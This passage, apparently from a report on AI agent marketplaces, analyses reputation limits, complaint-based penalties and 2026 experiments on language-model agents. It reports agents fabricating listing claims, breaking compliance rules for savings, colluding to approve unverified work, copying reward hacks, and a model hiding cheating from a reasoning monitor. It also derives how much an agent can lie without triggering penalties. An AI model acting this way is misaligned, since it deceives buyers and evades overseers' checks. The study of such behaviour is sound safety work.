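Identity verification can limit each person to one reviewer account, so that 100 fake ratings require 100 people, although some people would probably rent out their accounts. But a public ledger that ties purchases to verified people would reveal who hires which agents, and people without acceptable documents could not post reviews. The blindly signed pseudonyms that Friedman and Resnick proposed would protect privacy better, but they would still need a trusted issuer, which an open registry is meant to avoid.

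Xiong and colleagues suggest limiting the combined influence of accounts that share a funder. This requires no documents, but operators would soon learn to fund their accounts through large exchanges. The market would then have to either treat all of an exchange's customers as one reviewer or exempt exchanges and let the fake accounts through.

### AgentValve's limit on losses

*AgentValve* proposes a system that limits how much money buyers can risk on a group of fake accounts, without trying to identify them. The system records how much money each participant would trust particular others with, instead of giving sellers a public score. If a buyer trusts a familiar seller up to 10, and that seller trusts the coding agent up to 10, the buyer can pay the coding agent up to 10. If the buyer pays 10, the money goes straight to the agent, but the system reserves 10 of trust on both links until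 the buyer gives feedback.

Positive feedback releases the reserved trust and adds a direct link from buyer to seller worth the amount paid. Neutral feedback only releases it. Negative feedback destroys it, so later buyers can't rely on the same links.

Suppose honest participants extend trust to a dishonest group through two links, each worth 10. The group can open 10,000 accounts and declare any amount of trust among them, but every chain of trust from an honest buyer to the group must use one of those two links. Honest buyers therefore can't have more than 20 at risk with the whole group at any moment. The theorem behind this limit adapts an argument from Bazaar, a 2011 system for limiting fraud in online marketplaces.

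The system needs a set of honest participants, called TrustRoots, to supply the first links. A new seller can get a link worth 10 from a TrustRoot by paying a nonrefundable fee of 10, so splitting the money among many accounts gains it nothing. The analysis also assumes that the blockchain is secure and that honest buyers give their feedback before a deadline.

The preprint tests the limit on artificial networks and on a network of 1,055 participants built from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026. With 10,000 fake accounts, the amount at risk stayed at the limit, while two simple reputation rules allowed 10,000 times as much. The researchers had designed those rules so that permitted payments grew in proportion to the number of fake accounts. The test therefore checks that the software matches the theorem, and provides little evidence of how real attackers would behave.

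The limit also blocks many honest payments. In the Ethereum network, the system approved half of 100 sampled payments when it allowed up to eight chains of at most ten links. Another 44% were impossible under any settings, because the network didn't contain enough trust to support them. In an artificial network of 8,192 participants with six outgoing links each, the system approved every payment under the same settings. A young market with few established relationships would therefore probably have to reject many honest payments.

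Dishonest buyers can attack the network by giving honest sellers negative feedback, which destroys the trust along the chain. If chains can have at most ten links, each unit that the attackers pay to honest sellers can destroy at most nine units of trust between honest participants. This limit counts payments in full even if sellers later refund them, so the attack may cost less than the limit suggests. A buyer can also withhold feedback until the deadline passes, which ties up trust that others need.

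The limit applies to losses at one moment, not the total over time. A seller gains trust with every job that satisfies a buyer, even if the buyer is satisfied only because they haven't noticed the gaming. Suppose the coding agent sells gamed jobs for 10 each, and one buyer in ten notices before giving feedback. If the other nine are satisfied, each gamed job has a 90% chance of adding 10 to the trust honest buyers extend to the agent and a 10% chance of removing 10, for an average gain of 8.

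## Penalties when true quality is never observed

Some claims cost too much to verify. If an agent selling jackets says one is made from recycled fabric, only the seller knows whether this is true, and a platform with millions of listings can't send every jacket to a laboratory. It has only complaints from buyers who feel misled. Lei and colleagues simulate an easier case, in which every buyer learns a product's true quality after the purchase and can claim the seller's deposit if the listing was false.

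Large marketplaces already penalise sellers based on complaints. Amazon's *Order defect rate*, a policy for sellers in the United States, requires that fewer than 1% of a seller's orders over any 60 days lead to negative feedback, a successful refund claim or a disputed card payment. A seller above that limit may lose its selling privileges. eBay's *Service metrics policy* for Australia, updated in June 2026, charges sellers with far more "not as described" returns than their peers an extra 5.5% of each sale in the affected categories. From August 2026, the charge rises to 6.6% for sellers who stay at that level for four months.

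In one of eBay's examples, a watch seller receives stock with defective batteries from a new supplier. Buyers ask to return 7.8% of its sales, compared with 1.3% for its peers, so it gets the worst rating. The seller hasn't lied to anyone, but a complaint rate doesn't show whether the cause was bad luck or gaming.

Yang and colleagues designed the Complaint-driven Adaptive Reputation Penalty (CARP) for markets where language models write the listings. Buyers prefer listings with more attractive features, so the advertised features act as the proxy score, and an agent games that score by inventing features.

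### From lies to complaints

Let f be the share of the claims an agent adds to its listing that are untrue, and r its reputation on a scale from 0 to 1. The harm is H = b(r) × f, where b is the agent's exposure to buyers, which grows with its reputation. The platform observes neither f nor H, only the complaint rate

D = p_det × H + p_false × (1 − H) + noise.

Here p_det is the chance that a misled buyer complains, and p_false is the chance that a satisfied buyer complains by mistake. A complaint is weaker evidence than the audit findings behind the detection probability p, because nobody checks whether the complaint is justified.

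Suppose p_false is 0.05, p_det is 0.69 and exposure is 1. An honest agent then gets complaints on 5% of its sales, and an agent that invents half of its added claims gets them on 37%.

Buyers can't complain about a lie they never discover. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) simulated such markets with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as both experts and customers. Experts diagnosed a customer's problem as big or small, chose a treatment and set the bill. A customer could tell from the payoff whether the problem was solved, but not whether a cheaper treatment would have solved it. Over 16 rounds, experts kept cheating unless they were instructed to care about customers' outcomes as well as their own. Letting customers recognise experts they had used before had only small effects. It often reduced inadequate treatment and overcharging slightly, but increased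 unnecessary treatment.

### Why a flat penalty fails

In CARP's model, an agent's reputation rises each round by a share ρ of its distance from a perfect score, then falls by a penalty P. A lower reputation means fewer sales. The simplest penalty is a flat one, P = c × D, where c sets its strength.

This penalty also harms honest agents because they receive complaints too. An honest agent's reputation settles where recovery and penalty balance, at 1 − c × p_false/ρ. If c is 3 and ρ is 0.5, it settles at 0.7, or 3.5 stars out of five. A smaller c would reduce this harm but also deter lying less.

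A flat penalty also deters trusted agents too little. Yang and colleagues assume that buyers examine a trusted seller's claims less closely, so the probability of detection, p_det, falls as reputation rises. If it falls from 0.69 for an agent with no reputation to 0.15 for one with a perfect reputation, inventing half of the added claims raises the first agent's complaint rate by 32 percentage points but the second's by only 5. The trusted agent therefore gets a much smaller penalty for the same lies.

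CARP's penalty is

P = c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ).

The platform forgives complaint rates up to a tolerance band τ, which the preprint calls a deadband. The band is a fraction m above the false-complaint rate, so τ = (1 + m) × p_false. With p_false at 5% and m at 0.5, τ is 7.5%. An honest agent with complaints on 5% of its sales therefore pays no penalty, and its reputation recovers fully.

The slope λ raises the penalty for each excess complaint as an agent's reputation improves. Yang and colleagues set λ to the ratio of p_det at no reputation to p_det at perfect reputation, minus 1. In the example this is 0.69/0.15 − 1 = 3.6, the value they use, so the penalty per excess complaint is 4.6 times as large for a fully trusted agent as for a newcomer.

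The band partly cancels the effect of the slope, because the slope multiplies only the complaints above the band, and a trusted agent's lies produce few of those. The table gives the penalty as a multiple of c, with exposure set to 1 for both agents.

| Share of added claims that are false | Newcomer | Trusted agent without the slope | Trusted agent with the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
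| 20% | 0.103 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.295 | 0.025 | 0.115 |
| 100% | 0.615 | 0.075 | 0.345 |

When half the claims are false, the slope narrows the difference from about twelvefold to under threefold. Newcomers have less exposure in the full model, which would narrow it further. The platform can't remove the remaining difference by lowering the band for trusted agents, because honest trusted agents still receive false complaints on 5% of their sales.

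An honest agent with few sales can be penalized by chance, although Yang and colleagues say that the band makes the penalty fair to honest agents by construction. Their claim holds for the average complaint rate, but an honest agent with 100 sales per round would exceed 7.5% in about one round in eight, while one with 1,000 sales almost never would. eBay protects small sellers by ignoring its worst rating unless at least ten different buyers have reported a problem. A minimum of ten complaints would reduce the 100-sale agent's chance of a mistaken penalty to about 3% per round. eBay also has a tolerance band, treating any rate below 1% as average in most categories, however low the peers' rates are.

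### What the platform has to assume

The platform doesn't know which agents are honest, so it can't estimate p_false directly. Yang and colleagues suggest using a low quantile of the complaint rates instead, meaning a rate near the bottom of the distribution. This works if nearly honest agents are the largest group, and Yang and colleagues would use a lower quantile where lying is more common.

No quantile helps if all the newcomers lie. If even the most honest of them invent a fifth of their added claims, they draw complaints on about 18% of their sales, which the platform would mistake for noise. It would then set τ at about 0.27, and a newcomer could invent a third of its claims without a penalty. eBay's comparison with peers has the same weakness, because a seller who misleads buyers looks average in a category where most sellers do the same.

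The platform can't estimate from complaints how p_det changes with reputation, because a trusted agent with few complaints may be honest or may be lying to buyers who trust it too much to object. Yang and colleagues therefore assume both a curve for how believable agents become as their reputation grows and a rate at which belief reduces complaints. Using a slope of 3.6 means assuming that about 78% of complaints from misled buyers disappear by the time an agent has a perfect reputation.

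The direction of the effect is plausible. In *Social influence bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor ran a randomised experiment on a social news site and found that an earlier positive rating made further positive ratings 32% more likely. But rating a post differs from complaining about a purchase, and some buyers may complain more readily when a five-star seller disappoints them.

Yang and colleagues report that a grid search, which tries many combinations of values, gave roughly the same slope and band. That supports their algebra more than their assumptions, since the simulator also relies on some rule for how complaints fall with reputation. They leave estimating the effect from audits to future work. A platform could check its assumptions by auditing a small sample of listings, and would have to guess if it could audit none.

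### Telling agents to be honest

Yang and colleagues tested CARP in simulated markets built from the real catalogues of 3,350 brands, which list 793,678 products. Each market had 30 merchants, one per brand, and the main results average over 30 randomly drawn markets. The merchants ran on four models that are now old: Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash. Each merchant saw its rivals' listings and some of its own product's true features, then wrote a listing. A claim counted as fabricated if the full catalogue record didn't support it.

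The researchers first tried instructing merchants to list only genuine features. In an initial test with 150 listings for each combination of model and prompt, merchants under competitive pressure still fabricated features 63–80% of the time. When the prompt stressed winning, the rate was 82–99% with no mention of honesty and 43–93% with six wordings of the instruction, which ranged from a polite request to a checklist.

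The most effective wording warned merchants that false claims would lead to complaints and a penalty. It reduced fabrication to 48% for GPT-4.1-mini and 43% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, but the two open models still fabricated 81% and 72% of the time.

These rates are high partly because the prompts contradict themselves. One told merchants that their only objective was to beat competitors. Another told them to match every feature that a top rival advertised and to "ignore generic disclaimers", which a model could easily read as permission to ignore the honesty instruction. Catalogue records can also be incomplete, so some claims counted as fabricated may have been true.

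Fabrication was much rarer in an experiment with a milder set-up. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open models write sales pitches from product descriptions, with instructions to stay truthful. A separate model classified 0.9% of one model's pitches and 2.3% of the other's as misrepresenting the product. After El and Zou trained the models on the pitches that simulated customers preferred, the rates rose to between 1.3% and 2.6%. These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Yang and colleagues, who measured fabrication as a share of added claims rather than of pitches, but that difference probably doesn't explain so large a gap.

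The higher figures therefore show that an honesty instruction is weak when the same prompt also tells the agent to win no matter what. They don't show how often a selling agent lies by default. The weakness still matters to a platform because operators write the prompts, and the platform may never see them.

### How the rules compared

Yang and colleagues compared CARP with several other ways of turning complaints into a penalty. One averages complaints, giving more weight to recent ones. Beta reputation uses the whole history, while CUSUM adds up excess complaints and penalises an agent when the total crosses a threshold. The table shows the share of normal sales that an honest merchant kept under each rule.

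| Rule | Honest sales retained |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 100% |
| CARP | 100% |
| Weighted recent complaints | 96% |
| Beta reputation | 96% |
| CUSUM | 96% |
| Flat penalty with c = 3 | 91% |
| CARP without the tolerance band | 89% |

The last row shows that the band protects honest merchants, since CARP without it did worse than the flat penalty. The other rules might also improve with a similar band, but the comparison doesn't include versions with one.

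The researchers measure welfare as minus the sum of two losses: the share of buyers misled and the share of sales that honest merchants lose to false complaints. A platform with full information could remove every false claim and would score zero. CARP had the best welfare of any rule with each of the four models, and the researchers say it closed most of the gap to the full-information benchmark. They report welfare only as curves on a logarithmic scale, so the size of the remaining gap is hard to judge.

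In this comparison, every merchant also received a reflection note called SPARC, so the welfare results reflect the CARP penalty and the note together. A platform that introduced only the penalty should expect smaller welfare gains.

### Did the penalty or the note change behavior?

When a merchant's reputation falls in a round, SPARC adds a short note to the merchant's context. The note says that the merchant's reputation and sales have dropped, that whatever it last changed is hurting it, and that it should reverse the change. The note doesn't mention honesty or fabrication. In the version with memory, after the first fall, a note telling the merchant not to bring the change back stays in its context for the rest of the run.

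Yang and colleagues ran four versions, or arms, of a six-round market to separate the effect of the note from that of the penalty. Two arms used a placebo note of similar length that asked merchants to review the organisation and wording of their listings. Merchants received it in the same rounds in which their counterparts in arm D received the real note.

| Arm | Penalty | Note | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
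| A | No | None | Baseline |
| B | No | Placebo | Within 4 percentage points of A |
| C | Yes | Placebo | About the same as B |
| D | Yes | SPARC with memory | 17 to 62 points lower than B |

The penalty alone barely changed what merchants wrote. With the SPARC note, fabrication fell by 57 and 62 points for the two open models and by 17 and 34 points for the two closed ones. Without memory, merchants stopped fabricating when their reputation fell and started again when it recovered.

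Yang and colleagues interpret this as self-interest, because merchants lied when lying had no penalty and held back when it lost them sales. But merchants in arm C also lost sales by lying, and they kept lying. Arms C and D had the same penalty rule and differed only in the text of the note. The note in arm D told merchants to undo their last change, and they may simply have obeyed it.

The researchers could help settle this by adding a fifth arm that lowers merchants' reputations at random, regardless of what they wrote, and sends the same SPARC note. If fabrication fell as far as it did in arm D, the instruction would explain most of the effect. The penalty would still be useful for sending the note to merchants whose recent changes drew complaints.

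The merchants' stated reasons give some support to the self-interest account. Under the penalty with SPARC, merchants blamed a fall in reputation or sales on a claim they had added in 62–80% of their explanations. When the prompt instead explained every round that false claims reduce reputation and sales, they did so in 27–69% of explanations, but fabrication stayed near 50%, compared with 6–31% with SPARC. However, these are the models' own accounts, and a merchant that has just read that its last change hurt its sales is likely to repeat the point.

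Arm C is the most important result for the claim that penalties deter. The deterrence condition is met when honesty is more profitable than dishonesty, but it predicts behavior only if agents notice the difference and act on it. The simulated agents in Shi and colleagues' test of stakes did so because they were programmed to. The merchants in arm C were told to maximise long-run sales and could see their ratings, but they either didn't connect the fall in ratings with their own claims or didn't act on the connection.

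Six rounds may have been too few, and no human operator was watching. An operator whose sales collapsed might rewrite the prompt, change the model or add a note like SPARC. The platform can't add notes to a merchant's context directly, but it could message every penalised account to explain what drew the complaints.

A penalty can also protect buyers without deterring anyone. An agent with a poor rating sells less, so its lies reach fewer people even if it never changes its listing. This works only if the operator can't switch to a new account.

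### Lying inside the tolerance band

An agent that understands CARP can lie just enough to stay within the tolerance band. With full exposure and no random noise, it reaches the edge of the band when

p_det × f + p_false × (1 − f) = (1 + m) × p_false.

Solving for f gives the most it can fabricate without a penalty:

f* = m × p_false / (p_det − p_false).

Neither c nor λ appears in the formula, so a harsher penalty doesn't reduce this amount. As with stakes and false positives, the amount depends on the gap between how often the guilty and the innocent are flagged. The results below use p_false = 0.05 and m = 0.5.

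| Chance that a misled buyer complains (p_det) | Fabrication that escapes penalty (f*) |
|---|---|
| 0.69 | 4% |
| 0.30 | 10% |
| 0.15 | 25% |
| 0.10 | 50% |
| 0.075 or less | 100% |

The rule fails when p_det falls to (1 + m) × p_false, which is 0.075 here. At that point, an agent can add only false claims and still draw no more complaints than the platform allows for as noise. If p_det falls below p_false, lying even lowers the complaint rate.

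Narrowing the band helps only a little. Halving m to 0.25 halves f* as long as p_det stays above the point of collapse. But the honest agent with 100 sales per round would then exceed the band by chance in nearly one round in four.

The formula uses a single p_det, although CARP's slope is based on the assumption that p_det falls with reputation. In the earlier example, a newcomer can fabricate 4% of its added claims without a penalty, while a fully trusted agent, which also reaches more buyers, can fabricate 25%.

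Yang and colleagues also report how much harm to buyers remains when a perfectly rational liar exploits the band. This harm, which is a different quantity from f*, was 0.023 under their standard settings, 0.088 when p_det dropped to 0.3, and 0.125 when p_false rose to 0.20.

Their language models were poor at exploiting the band. The researchers told the merchants to stay just below the small rate of complaints that the platform forgave, but didn't tell them the number. The merchants overshot, fabricating 47–77% of their added claims. Their reputations collapsed, but they still caused harm of 0.24–0.35 under CARP, at least ten times as much as the rational liar. A more capable agent might do less damage in each round and keep its good rating indefinitely.

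How close real markets come to the point of collapse depends on how many misled buyers complain. Raval (2018), in *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?*, compared lists of victims with complaints in nine American consumer-protection cases, most of them involving fraud. Complaints ranged from 0.35 to 144 per 1,000 victims. In the five cases with average losses of roughly $30 to $110, there were never more than eight per 1,000, and in the four with larger losses there were at least 28. Most of the victims had no return button, and they complained to public agencies and consumer bodies, so a marketplace would probably hear from more of its buyers, but it would also receive more mistaken complaints.

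Some groups of victims complain less than others. Raval estimates that complaints per victim fall by 61% as the share of Black residents in a postal area rises from zero to 100%, and by 43% for the same rise in the share of Hispanic residents. If p_det for a trusted agent is normally 0.15, a 61% fall reduces it to about 0.06, below the point of collapse. An agent that sold mainly to those customers could then invent every claim it adds and keep a perfect rating.

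Yang and colleagues propose a better complaint signal. A platform could ask a random sample of buyers whether the product matched its listing, instead of waiting for them to complain. This would raise p_det for faults buyers can notice, such as a jacket that leaks. It would not help with the recycled fabric, because buyers who can't tell they were misled would report being satisfied.

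## How language-model agents respond to penalties in experiments

The deterrence condition assumes that agents weigh what they gain by gaming against what they expect to lose. The language models in the CARP experiment barely responded to the penalty until they received a note with instructions to undo their last change. Several preprints from 2026 test the same assumption in other settings.

### Fines of different sizes

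Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, gave twelve language models a choice much like the one in the deterrence condition. Each model played a company's purchasing assistant, was told to watch costs, and picked one of five suppliers. An environmental rule required a certified supplier, and the cheapest of these charged $5,200. The cheapest supplier overall was uncertified, charged $2,800 and delivered sooner, so breaking the rule saved the company $2,400.

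Some prompts mentioned no fine, while the others gave the size of the fine and described the chance of an audit in words. The researchers translated these descriptions into rough probabilities for their own analysis.

| Fine | Chance of an audit | Expected fine | Choice that costs the company least |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,400 | "Unlikely but possible" (20%) | $480 | Break the rule |
| $4,800 | "Possible" (50%) | $2,400 | Either |
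| $7,200 | "Likely" (80%) | $5,760 | Follow the rule |

When the prompt stated the rule as a command and mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models followed it every time. Adding the smallest fine cut compliance to 34% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash and 48% for Google's Gemma 4. The largest fine brought Gemini back to 100%. Five other models followed the rule every time with the smallest fine, even though breaking it would have saved the company money.

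Okamoto and colleagues compare the drop in compliance to a study of daycare centres, where parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they treated it as a price. They argue that standard deterrence theory can't explain why a small fine reduces compliance. But the theory can explain it if a model expects serious consequences for breaking an unexplained rule, because learning that the fine is small then lowers the penalty it expects. A market that advertised a small stake and rare audits might reduce compliance in the same way.

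Other details in the prompt often mattered more than the fine. When the prompt mentioned the smallest fine and described the rule without commanding anything, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast had a compliance rate of 8%, which rose to 92% when the prompt added that another company had paid a fine. When an employee mentioned an urgent deadline, compliance fell to 9% or less for every model. When the prompt called the rule optional, Gemini followed it in only 18% of runs under the largest fine, although breaking it would have cost the company $3,360 more on average than it saved.

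Each combination of model and prompt had at most 25 usable runs, so individual percentages could be off by about ten points either way. The models made a single choice in a fictional company, and the company would have paid the fine.

### Penalising agents that already collude

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested penalties on agents that had already learned to break a rule together. The agents played a game from an earlier study by Shi, Zhang and Yang (not the *AME* researchers). Two agents each check a piece of code for bugs and then judge whether the other got the answer right. The rules allow an agent to approve its partner's work only after reading the complete log of that work. But the shortest logs are 2,000 characters long and messages can hold only 200, so an agent that obeys the rules has to reject everything.

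An agent earns 10 points if it judges its partner's work correctly and another 10 if its partner judges the agent's work correctly. The work is usually correct, so approving it usually earns points. Cahyono counted an episode as collusive when both agents approved, and saved each pair's history after its second collusive episode. Each saved pair then continued from that point under different conditions. The table shows the share of later episodes that were collusive, for 15 pairs per model.

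| What changed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| 10-point penalty without explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| 10-point penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Rewards stop and agents know it | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Rewards stop and agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The penalty applied to every approval, so the chance of detection was 100%. Without an explanation, the penalty still made no statistically significant difference. In the other version, an audit message stated that the agent's approval broke the policy and showed its remaining reward. This version reduced collusion in all 15 GPT-6-Luna pairs but in only six DeepSeek pairs and three Gemini pairs. Both versions deducted the same 10 points, so the wording probably explains most of the difference between them.

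The penalty may also have been too small. If both agents' work is correct, mutual approval earns each agent 20 points, or 10 after the penalty, while mutual rejection earns them nothing. An agent no longer gains from its own approval, because the penalty cancels the 10 points it earns, but it still gains when its partner approves. Two agents that expect to keep working together therefore have a reason to keep approving each other's work. More generally, if a share x of the work is correct, each agent averages 20x − 10 points under mutual approval and 20(1 − x) under mutual rejection. The pair still gains by colluding whenever more than three quarters of the work is correct, and only a penalty of at least 20 points would remove the gain in every case.

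The weak response to the penalty therefore doesn't prove that the agents ignored their payoffs. Better evidence is that DeepSeek and Gemini pairs kept colluding almost as before when the rewards ended, even though approving then earned nothing and still broke the rule. The rewards started the collusion, since pairs that had never received them didn't collude at all. The agents' record of past episodes sustained it, since pairs whose memories Cahyono erased when the rewards stopped didn't collude either.

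Lifting the limit on messages was the most effective remedy that left the agents' memories intact, which let them follow the rule and still approve good work. Cahyono told the agents that complete logs would now fit and made one partner's work faulty for three episodes. The other agent approved the faulty work in none of 45 cases for GPT-6-Luna and DeepSeek and in two of 45 for Gemini.

This result is hard to compare with the table because it measures approval of faulty work, while the table measures approval of unverified work. The agents might have rejected faulty work even with the limit. In a small trial that kept the limit, colluding GPT-6-Luna agents approved wrong work in only two of 27 cases after their partner admitted it might be wrong. Still, making honest work possible removes the conflict between the rule and the reward, which a penalty does not do.

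The main results come from one kind of task and from pairs that began colluding within ten episodes, so they may overstate how persistent collusion is. In a trial with five GPT-6-Luna pairs on database searches, the audit message cut collusion to one episode in 20. Cahyono also cites more encouraging studies. In *Breaking the secret* (Liu and colleagues, 2026), making agents forfeit deposits when caught reduced collusion. In *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026), an enforced rule against collusion worked in a simulated market, while a rule that appeared only in the prompt was unreliable.

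### Punishment by other agents

Economists often study punishment with a public goods game. Four players each receive 20 tokens a round for ten rounds and decide how many to put in a shared pot. Every token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to each player, so contributing a token costs the player 0.6 tokens but benefits the group. In one version, players can then pay a token to take three from someone else. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) compares language-model agents with human players, whose final-round contributions were about 12 tokens higher when they had this option.

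Teo ran the game with six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an older family of open models. The option to punish lowered final-round contributions at every size, by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens.

Teo attributes the fall to the cost of the punishment, because calling it a fee or a deduction made no consistent difference. The working draft explains how models play the game more generally with level-k theory, which classifies players by how many steps ahead they reason about one another. A level-0 player has no strategy, a level-1 player makes the best reply to a level-0 player, and so on. Teo argues that a model picks a level that its training associates with the type of game and keeps to it instead of learning from each round. In a related test, at all but one of the randomness settings, the largest model contributed its usual amount in a round labelled as the last, although nobody could punish or reward it afterwards.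 However, Teo notes that larger models in another study stopped cooperating in the last round, so the finding may not apply to more capable agents.

The choice of whom to punish may also have discouraged contributions. In three of the six model sizes, agents that contributed more tended to receive more punishment, which gave them a reason to contribute less. Only the largest model clearly punished low contributors more, with each extra token contributed going with about 0.25 less punishment. If that figure counts punishment points, each of which took three tokens from its target, an agent that contributed another token avoided losing 0.75 tokens to punishment and gave up 0.6. Contributions should then have risen, but they fell by 0.51. The 0.25 figure is approximate because the software recorded a zero for any punishment decision it couldn't read.

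Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran the same game with a wider range of open models. The option to punish significantly reduced final-round contributions in four of the nine models for which a comparison was possible, and contributions fell most in the models that spent most on punishment.

Another experiment in the same study tested more directly whether models follow payoffs. One player offers another a share of 100 points, and the second player can either accept it or reject it and receive 40 points instead. A player that wants the most points should reject offers below 40 and accept those above. Only one of the twelve models did so consistently, and it was the only one trained specifically to reason. Another accepted every offer, even those of 10 points. Bin Tareaf also found that reversing the order of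 two options reduced one model's cooperation in a separate game by 58 percentage points. All twelve models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, so more capable models may do better.

### Cheating that spreads by example

An agent can also pick up cheating from other agents' work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, about 80% of which ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade getting round the test and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. An agent counted as cheating if it broke this rule to pass the test.

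The table gives results for gpt-5.6-luna from several of the experiments. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' earlier work.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the problem, working alone | 7% |
| An empty team record and a statement that work passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled accepted | 96% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled accepted until an audit reversed it | 68% |
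| A teammate's cheat, almost always rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |

In a follow-up experiment, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated when they read the statement about acceptance, compared with four of 68 in teams that saw an empty record without the statement. Being in a team therefore didn't explain the rise from 7% to 33%. The statement offered no money and only told agents what counted as success.

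The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat broke the rule. Even when an automatic check had labelled the cheat as rejected, most agents copied it. Vaid suggests that agents copy because an accepted cheat looks like permission and even a rejected one shows how to pass the faulty test. If a market publishes its findings against sellers, other agents might therefore learn from them how to game the score.

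The line about the audit also told agents that the teammate "was penalized". The lower rate of copying could therefore reflect the reversed label, the teammate's punishment or both. None of the experiments penalized the agents whose behavior they measured, so the results show how agents respond to approval and example, not how much a penalty would deter them.

Warnings from honest agents often worked better than rejection. When the record showed an unlabelled cheat, one warning in the team's chat cut the number of agents that cheated from 54 of 84 to 18. In another experiment, one warning cut it from 61 of 80 to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. But when the record labelled the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

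The differences between models were as large as most of these effects. With no accepted cheat in the record, 9% of gpt-4.1 agents cheated, and with one, 86% did. The same change raised the share for gpt-5.6-terra from 17% to 58%, while gpt-5.6-luna started at 44% and reached 96%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues (2026) in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may depend on the task.

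In networks of 256 agents without labels, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But on the next problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every problem had a faulty test, so cheating may spread less in real markets, where correct work usually passes the tests.

The results suggest that undetected gaming can harm a market beyond the one bad job. With a detection probability of 0.1, the market would record nine out of ten gamed jobs as accepted, and any agent that could read those records might copy the gaming. Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

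### Why the penalties had so little effect

One explanation is that the agent can't spend its points, and nothing happens to it if it finishes with few. Paying in real money might make little difference, because the money would still belong to the operator. But points may still have influenced the agents in Cahyono's game, since pairs colluded only if they had received rewards. Each reward came with a written review of the agents' verdicts, so the agents may have responded to the review instead of the points. An experiment could separate the two by giving some pairs only the points and others only the review.

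Agents may also fail to respond to a penalty because they don't know what it was for. The audit message's effect on GPT-6-Luna supports this, as does the response to the note in the CARP experiment. But an explanation helps some models much more than others. DeepSeek and Gemini pairs kept colluding in more than 80% of episodes even when the message named the violation.

The idea that context outweighs payoffs fits more of the evidence. An urgent deadline, a statement about acceptance and the order of two options all changed behavior without changing what the agent could earn. Payoffs still matter for some models. A larger fine raised Gemini 3 Flash's compliance from 34% to 100% with the same rule and suppliers. Agents seem to treat a penalty as one piece of information among many, and its weight depends on the model and the rest of the prompt. Market operators can't tell from the deterrence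 condition alone whether a particular agent will game its scores, so they would have to test it.

### Penalties for operators

A defender of stakes can reply that the agent doesn't have to understand the penalty. Slashing takes money from the operator, who can replace the agent, retrain it, change its instructions or withdraw it from the market.

Suppose the coding agent games a third of its jobs but uses as much computing on those as on honest ones, so the operator saves nothing. If each gamed job has a 0.1 chance of detection and puts a fee of 10 and a stake of 50 at risk, gaming costs the operator an average of 2 per job, counting all jobs. The operator would pay up to 2 more per job for a model that never gamed. Without the stake, it would pay at most 0.33 more. If each gamed job saved the operator 6, the savings would cancel the penalties, and the stake would have to be larger to make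 switching to the honest model worthwhile.

Vaid's comparison of models suggests that replacing an agent could greatly reduce gaming, at least on some tasks. Replacement may not work if the agent has learned to collude with a partner that stays. Cahyono replaced one agent in each colluding pair with a fresh copy of the same model while rewards continued. Collusion formed again within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs with GPT-6-Luna, all 15 with DeepSeek and 13 of 15 with Gemini. Collusion also formed again in 69 of 90 runs when the replacement was a different model. Replacing both agents worked better for GPT-6-Luna and Gemini, but an operator can't replace a partner that belongs to someone else.

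Changing the instructions can also help. Okamoto and colleagues told their models to obey the law whatever the user asked. When employees pressured the models, this instruction raised average compliance by 76 percentage points for Grok but only 7 for GLM 4.7 Flash. If a model treats fines as a business cost, the researchers suggest leaving the size of the fines out of its instructions. The operator would then weigh the penalty and give the agent a plain rule.

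Retraining could backfire. Vaid describes an experiment by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) in which a model's training reward depended partly on a monitor that read its written reasoning. Under strong optimisation, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intentions in that reasoning. An operator who penalised an agent each time it got caught might similarly teach it to hide gaming better, which would lower the probability of detection, on which the stake depends.

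None of these experiments included an operator with money at risk, so they can't show how operators would respond to losing a stake. A marketplace could test this by randomly assigning operators to post large or small stakes and auditing both groups equally often. It would need to record which operators changed their models or instructions and which left, since gaming could fall because the operators who gamed most had quit. It could also tell only some of the penalised operators what the audit had found, to learn whether they need an explanation to fix the problem.

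The marketplace could run identical, unmodified agents under both low and high stakes to separate the operator's response from the agent's. If those agents gamed equally often but gaming fell among the operators with high stakes who stayed in the market, the stakes would be reducing gaming by changing what operators do. The marketplace would need to audit roughly 435 jobs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in gaming from 10% of jobs to 5%. In practice it would need more, because jobs by the same operator tend to be alike.
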